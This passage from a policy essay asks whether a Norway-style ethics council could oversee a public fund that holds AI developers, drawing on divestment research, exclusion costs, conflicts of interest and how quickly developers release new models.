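| Review and a way back | Transfers | Review transfers; buying back a sold stake mostly does not | Becomes a yearly review of orders |
| Finding separate from remedy | Works if the finding is public | Fails unless a regulator or customer can act | Works with a deadline, but not for urgent releases |

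## Where the comparison fails

Norway's council could recommend selling the fund's shares in almost any company because the fund held small stakes in a very large number of companies, all of them abroad. A fund built on AI wealth might hold large stakes in a few companies, many of them in its own country. Excluding one would then cost more, and the government would have more reasons to avoid it.

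### The cost of excluding one company

When a fund sells its shares in a company and spreads the money over its other holdings, its return changes by the company's share of the fund times the difference between the company's return and that of the other holdings. If the company made up 5 percent of the fund and returned 20 percent in a year when the other holdings returned 10 percent, selling it would lower the fund's return that year by half a percentage point.

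Shares make up 72.1 percent of the Norwegian fund. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Investment areas* puts the number of companies at around 7,200, so the average holding is about 0.01 percent of the fund. The Nvidia stake is much larger, at $62 billion or about 2.7 percent of the fund, based on figures in Business Today's *Norway Wealth Fund Posts Record US$184 Billion Profit In First Half* (2026). The table shows how much return different funds would forgo if an excluded company beat their other holdings by 10 percentage points in one year.

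| Fund and excluded company | Company's share of the fund | Return missed (percentage points) | Missed per $100 billion in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian fund, average company | 0.01% | 0.001 | $1 million |
| Norwegian fund, Nvidia | 2.7% | 0.27 | $270 million |
| Fund with a tenth of its value in one company | 10% | 1 | $1 billion |
| Fund holding six AI developers equally | 16.7% | 1.7 | $1.7 billion |

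A fund that excludes a company making up a tenth of its value could miss a percentage point of return if that company's shares outperform the others. That equals a third of a year's spending at Norway's rate of 3 percent of the fund. The shares could also underperform, so exclusion mainly makes a concentrated fund's return less predictable.

Norway has a domestic fund of roughly this kind, the smaller Government Pension Fund Norway, which invests mostly in Norwegian companies. The state body Folketrygdfondet manages it, and according to its *Portfolio overview*, Equinor made up 11 percent of the shares it managed in mid-2026. The Council on Ethics screens only the foreign fund, so it has never had to consider a domestic sale on that scale.

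A diversified fund could do without the biggest companies more easily than the Norwegian debate suggested. In a letter to the Ministry of Finance, *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026), Norges Bank calculated how a global share index would have performed from 1994 to June 2026 with a ceiling on each company's weight. The index returned 8.80 percent a year without a ceiling, 8.82 percent with a ceiling of 3 percent, 8.71 percent with a ceiling of 1 percent, and 8.67 percent with a ceiling of 0.25 percent, which trimmed 63 companies on average.

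The 0.13 points lost under the strictest ceiling would leave an investor with roughly 4 percent less money after 32 years. Excluding the 63 companies would probably have cost more, since it would have removed about 28 percent of the index instead of 12. Norges Bank advised against ceilings, partly because an investor might miss the companies with the best prospects. But the estimated loss is modest, even over a period that ended with a boom in the largest technology shares.

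This reply does not help a fund that owns only AI companies, because it could only reinvest the money from a sale in other AI companies. If it held six developers equally and dropped one, each of the others would grow from 16.7 to 20 percent of the fund, and the next exclusion would cost more. The remaining companies would also share many of the same risks. Norges Bank noted that many of the largest companies in its index depend on the return on AI infrastructure, American technology regulation and access to advanced chips. In the bank's 2025 stress test, where AI failed to deliver the productivity gains that investors expected, the Norwegian fund lost 35 percent of its value. A fund with only AI shares would presumably lose much more.

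A fund that owned every large developer would have one advantage over a fund that owned only one. If a council's finding made one developer delay a product, some customers would switch to a rival that the fund also owned, and the fund would recover part of the lost profit.

### Why selling shares does so little

An exclusion is meant to end the fund's complicity, and selling the shares does that whatever happens to the company. Many people also hope the sale will put pressure on the company. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) explains why it rarely does. When a fund sells existing shares, the buyer pays the fund, and the company's cash does not change. The sale can therefore influence the company in only two ways. The new owners might push harder for good conduct than the old ones did, which is unlikely when the old owners sold because they cared more. Or the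 sale might lower the share price, so the company has to offer investors a higher return on new projects and drops some of them.

The size of that second effect depends on how much money refuses the targeted companies, how much of the market those companies make up, and how closely their shares move with everyone else's. A simplified calculation shows how these combine. Let *s* be the share of investors' money that refuses the targeted companies, *d* those companies' share of the market, *ρ* the correlation between their returns and the rest of the market's, and *p* the extra return that investors want for holding shares instead of safe bonds. If the targeted shares are about as volatile as the market, the company has to offer an additional return of about

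*p* × (1 − *ρ*²) × *d* × *s* / (1 − *s*).

Suppose *p* is 6 percent, *ρ* is 0.9, the targeted companies are a quarter of the market, and investors with 2 percent of the money refuse to hold them. The additional return is then 0.006 percentage points, or 0.6 basis points. It is tiny because the investors with the other 98 percent each have to buy only a little more, and because a share that moves almost like the rest of the market adds little risk to what they already own. If investors with 80 percent of the money refused, the last factor would rise from 0.02 to 4 and the additional return to more than a percentage point.

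Berk and van Binsbergen used their own formula and American data to estimate the effect on a company's cost of capital at 0.44 basis points. For a company considering a $1 billion data centre, that is an extra $44,000 a year in required profit. They calculated that socially responsible investors would need to hold more than 80 percent of the market to make a significant difference. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, Berk used a trade association's much higher estimate of how much money follows ethical criteria and still put the effect at only 8 basis points, or $800,000 a year for the same data centre. Berk and van Binsbergen also found little effect on share prices when companies entered or left the index that the largest social index fund follows.

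Other researchers have found larger gaps. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) cites a 2019 study in which companies with clearly worse environmental and social scores had expected returns 0.13 percentage points a month higher, or about 1.6 points a year. Selling would matter a great deal if investors' dislike of these companies caused the whole gap, but investors may also demand higher returns because the companies face a higher risk of lawsuits or new laws. The size of the gap doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

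A sale could also work by changing what other people expect. Ewers, Donges and colleagues (2019), in *Divestment may burst the carbon bubble*, modelled investors who sell fossil fuel shares because they come to expect strong climate policy, and found that such sales could help reduce emissions alongside policy and social movements. Norway's exclusions might have some of this effect, since investors in other countries have long used them as a reference, according to *Etisk forvaltning av oljefondet*, a report for the Norwegian trade union confederation LO. Excluding an AI developer might similarly convince investors that regulation was coming. But that would work best if governments were in fact preparing to regulate, and the company would then be responding mostly to the governments rather than to the exclusion.

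### Why votes do more, if the fund has them

*Exit vs. Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2021) compares selling shares with voting them. In its model, a company can pay to stop doing harm, and society gains if the harm is greater than the cost. Some shareholders give some weight to a stranger's loss when they make a decision.

Suppose a company does $100 million of harm a year and could stop for $60 million. A shareholder who owns a thousandth of a percent of the company would lose $600 if it stopped, and everyone together would gain a net $40 million. Someone who values a stranger's dollar at a tenth of a cent would count that gain as $40,000 and vote to stop. If most shareholders are at least this altruistic, the vote passes.

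Selling requires investors to care much more about others than voting does. Each seller gives up a good investment, and buyers who do not care about the harm undo most of the effect on the share price. In the same example, nobody would sell to influence the company unless at least one investor valued a stranger's dollar at 45 cents or more, and even then the sales might not be enough to make the company stop. If most shareholders are purely selfish, selling works better than voting because they would vote against any change, though selling still usually falls short.

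The model assumes that everyone knows how much harm the company does. Broccardo and colleagues point out that shareholders who think the harm is smaller act like shareholders who care less about it. This is a serious limit for AI, because a vote to delay a dangerous AI model could fail if most shareholders doubted the danger. Shareholders also cannot outvote a founder who controls the company.

The result is still awkward for passive public stakes, because a fund that gives up its votes loses a stronger tool than exclusion. A fund with a controlling stake hardly needs exclusion, since control of the company is the strongest tool available.

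### When the company needs new money

Selling existing shares moves them to another owner, but refusing to buy new ones can leave a company with less money, and AI developers have needed extraordinary amounts. If a company worth $100 billion wants to raise $10 billion and a state fund declines to supply $2 billion of it, three outcomes are possible. Other investors may replace the fund at the same price, and nothing changes. They may insist on a lower price. If they valued the company at only $90 billion, its existing owners would keep 90 percent of it instead of 90.9, a loss of about $1 billion, but the company would still raise the full $10 billion. Or nobody may replace the fund, and the company has $2 billion less to spend on computing.

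Berk and van Binsbergen expect other investors to fund any profitable project that a fund avoids. They think investors have more effect by paying for worthwhile projects that would otherwise lose money. AI safety research could be one such project, and a fund could finance it directly.

Broccardo and colleagues' argument is weaker for large private companies, where only a few investors can provide enough money. They cite a review which found that avoiding listed shares has little or no lasting effect on prices, while avoiding other kinds of investment can make raising money more expensive for a company. Anthropic's reluctant decision in 2025 to seek Gulf capital is good evidence that investors are not always interchangeable.

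The Norwegian fund buys almost all its shares on stock exchanges, so its council could do little by refusing to invest. A state fund that takes part in private funding rounds could screen a developer before paying, when its decision matters most. The two main American ideas, donated shares and shares collected as a tax, do not offer that opportunity because the government supplies no money to withhold. AI developers that list on a stock exchange also gain many more possible investors, so any single refusal matters less.

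### An owner that also makes the rules

The Norwegian fund owns 1.28 percent of Nvidia, and Norway does not regulate the company or depend on it for much tax. To protect that separation, the Norwegian Government insisted in its 2026 white paper that the fund is "not a policy tool" for anything except long-term saving.

A government that held shares in its own AI developers would also regulate them, buy from them and tax them, and these roles conflict. It would want cheap models as a customer but profit from expensive ones as an owner, and as a regulator it might have to forbid the most profitable product.

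If a safety rule cost an American developer $10 billion in profit, the federal government would lose $2.1 billion in corporate tax at the 21 percent rate, even if it owned no shares. With a 5 percent stake, the public's total loss would be about $2.5 billion. If the public owned half the company, as Sanders proposes, the loss would be about $6 billion. The difference would influence a regulator most when the evidence of danger was uncertain, because delaying the rule would bring in money now and the harm might never come.

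The same figures support a good reply. Any government that taxes a successful industry already profits from conduct it may have to restrict, and a 5 percent stake increases that interest by less than a fifth. Norway takes 78 percent of extra oil profits, owns two-thirds of Equinor and writes the safety and environmental rules for its own continental shelf. Countries can evidently manage this conflict of interest, but the record of Norway's ethics council shows little about how, because the council judged only foreign companies.

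Owning foreign companies did not remove every conflict either. Norges Bank told the ministry in a letter that many organisations, including the bank itself, rely heavily on services from American technology companies. Norway also had to worry about how Washington would react to a sale, a concern the American government would not have if it restricted its own companies by law.

A dividend would give citizens a conflict of interest, since their cheques would grow with the profits under review. This could matter even if, as Broccardo and colleagues' reasoning implies, anyone who cared even slightly about others would give up $100 of a Sanders cheque to prevent a disaster. Voters would notice the missing $100 but not the disaster it had prevented. They would have to trust someone's judgement that the danger had been real, and the government asking for that trust would also own the companies.

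### Harm that lies ahead and reaches everyone

Even when the council assessed future harm, as with the forest in Indonesia, it had solid evidence of who would be hurt and how. There is no comparable evidence for the gravest risks people attribute to AI, including engineered pandemics and systems that escape human control.

The rules refer to "unacceptable risk", so a council could in principle weigh a small chance of an enormous harm. If a model had a one in a thousand chance of causing a million deaths, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths, more than in most cases a council would see. But if experts' estimates of that chance ranged from one in 100,000 to one in 100, the expected toll would range from 10 to 10,000. The council's finding would then depend mainly on which expert it believed, and a company could fairly object to being blacklisted on that basis.

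A council could avoid much of this problem by judging a developer's precautions instead of predicting harm. A safety inspector can find that a factory owner has disabled the alarms without knowing when the factory will explode. Similarly, a council could ask whether a developer tested a model before release, followed its own published safety rules, and stopped when a test failed. These questions concern past conduct, but they do not help if a developer takes every accepted precaution and those precautions are inadequate.

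Norges Bank already makes judgements about rare disasters. Every year it maps geopolitical risks and writes scenarios for those that could hurt the fund most. It assigns a probability to each possible course of events and reviews the probabilities every quarter. The scenarios are confidential, but the bank publishes separate stress tests every year. An ethics council could similarly keep the details secret and publish a summary. But the bank has a strong reason to be accurate, because its errors cost the fund money. A council's finding could damage a company that had no way to test the secret evidence against it.

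The evidence a council needs is more likely to be secret for AI than for bulldozers, because anyone could photograph a demolition, while a developer's test results stay inside the company. The council would probably need a legal right to see those results, which Norway's council never had. It would probably also need members whom both the developer and the government trusted with the results.

Exclusion is also a weaker remedy when the harm could reach the fund's own owners. When the Norwegian fund sold its Caterpillar shares, it ended Norwegians' part in demolitions that hurt other people. If a fund sold its shares in an AI developer whose model later caused a pandemic, its owners would have avoided complicity but could still be killed by it. Someone who fears that outcome would want the fund to keep its shares and vote them, or would want a law to prevent it.

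A fund that owns a little of every company has some financial reason to stop any one of them from causing harm, because the damage can reduce the profits of the others. The Norwegian fund owns on average 1.5 percent of the world's listed companies. If one developer gained $50 billion by taking a risk that cost all other listed companies $200 billion, the fund would gain $0.75 billion and lose $3 billion. A fund that owned only that developer would only gain. A fund with large stakes only in AI developers would therefore have the most influence over them and the weakest financial reason to restrain them.

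### Council cases and model releases

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, about one new flagship model every three months. The table compares that pace with the time Norway spent on four cases.

| Case | Start | Decision | Months | Flagship models at one every three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar | New order confirmed, May 2025 | Exclusion, August 2025 | 3 | 1 |
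| Cognyte | Meta's report, December 2021 | Exclusion, December 2022 | 12 | 4 |
| KDDI | Army takes control of MPT, February 2021 | Observation, December 2023 | 34 | 11 |
| First International Bank of Israel | Council's first letter, April 2022 | Exclusion, August 2025 | 40 | 13 |

The comparison is rough because the start dates mark different events. The Caterpillar case also makes the process look faster than usual, because the council had studied the company before deliveries stopped in 2024 and only had to update its work. A first case against an AI developer would more likely take a year, and the model that prompted it would be several versions old by the time of the decision.

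That delay matters less if the council is judging a company's habits. A developer that releases models without proper tests will probably do so again, and a finding about its procedures would still apply to the next version. The recommendation on KDDI was still current after 34 months because its partnership with MPT had continued.

Delay matters much more when a single release does the damage. If a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no later decision can take them back. Even a quick finding would not lead to a quick sale. Norges Bank told the ministry that the Norwegian fund is so big that it has very little scope to sell rapidly in a crisis, and a fund that owned a tenth or half of a company would find it even harder. Only a regulator or a body inside the company, such as the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, could act in time.

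### Oil stays in the ground

Norway can take 78 percent of oil profits because its oil fields cannot be moved. A company that dislikes the terms can move its engineers and rigs to another country, but the state can then license the field to someone else. An AI developer can move nearly everything that makes it profitable, because its models are files and its researchers can work wherever they can get a visa.

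Norway's oil companies are much less able than AI developers to threaten to move abroad. Suppose a developer earns $4 billion a year in rent, and a levy takes half. If it could avoid the levy by moving abroad at a one-time cost of $10 billion, it would recover that cost in five years. The threat alone could persuade a government to lower the levy, or to be lenient with a developer that its ethics council had criticised.

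Some sources of AI profit are much less mobile. Data centres need land and a power supply, and customers stay where they are when a developer's head office moves. A government could tax what companies earn from customers in its territory, wherever the companies are based, though taxing foreign developers might lead to trade disputes.

Shares follow a company abroad better than a profits tax does. A public fund that owned 5 percent of a developer would still own 5 percent if the developer moved to another country. But the fund would own none of a new company started by staff who left. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it was worth $1.5 trillion when it listed five years later. A public fund that had owned half of OpenAI in 2020 would have received none of that. A government could respond by demanding shares in each new company as it grew, as the Sanders bill does for every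 company above its revenue threshold, but founders could then start the next one abroad.

The difference in mobility gives a public owner less room to be strict, whatever its ethics council finds, because researchers who disliked a fund's orders could resign and continue the same work elsewhere. Strictness could also attract staff, since some researchers might leave a developer that took too many risks.

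Norway's fund also diversified the country's wealth away from oil. Norway's financial wealth is now about five times the value of the petroleum still in the ground, according to European Pensions' *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management*. Only 2.9 percent of the fund's shares were in energy companies in the middle of 2026, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026* (2026), so a collapse in the oil price would hurt the state's future income much more than its savings. A country with a large AI industry that invested its public wealth in the same industry would have no such protection. If AI profits collapsed, its tax revenue, the value of its fund and the wages of many of the people who relied on the fund's payments would all fall together.
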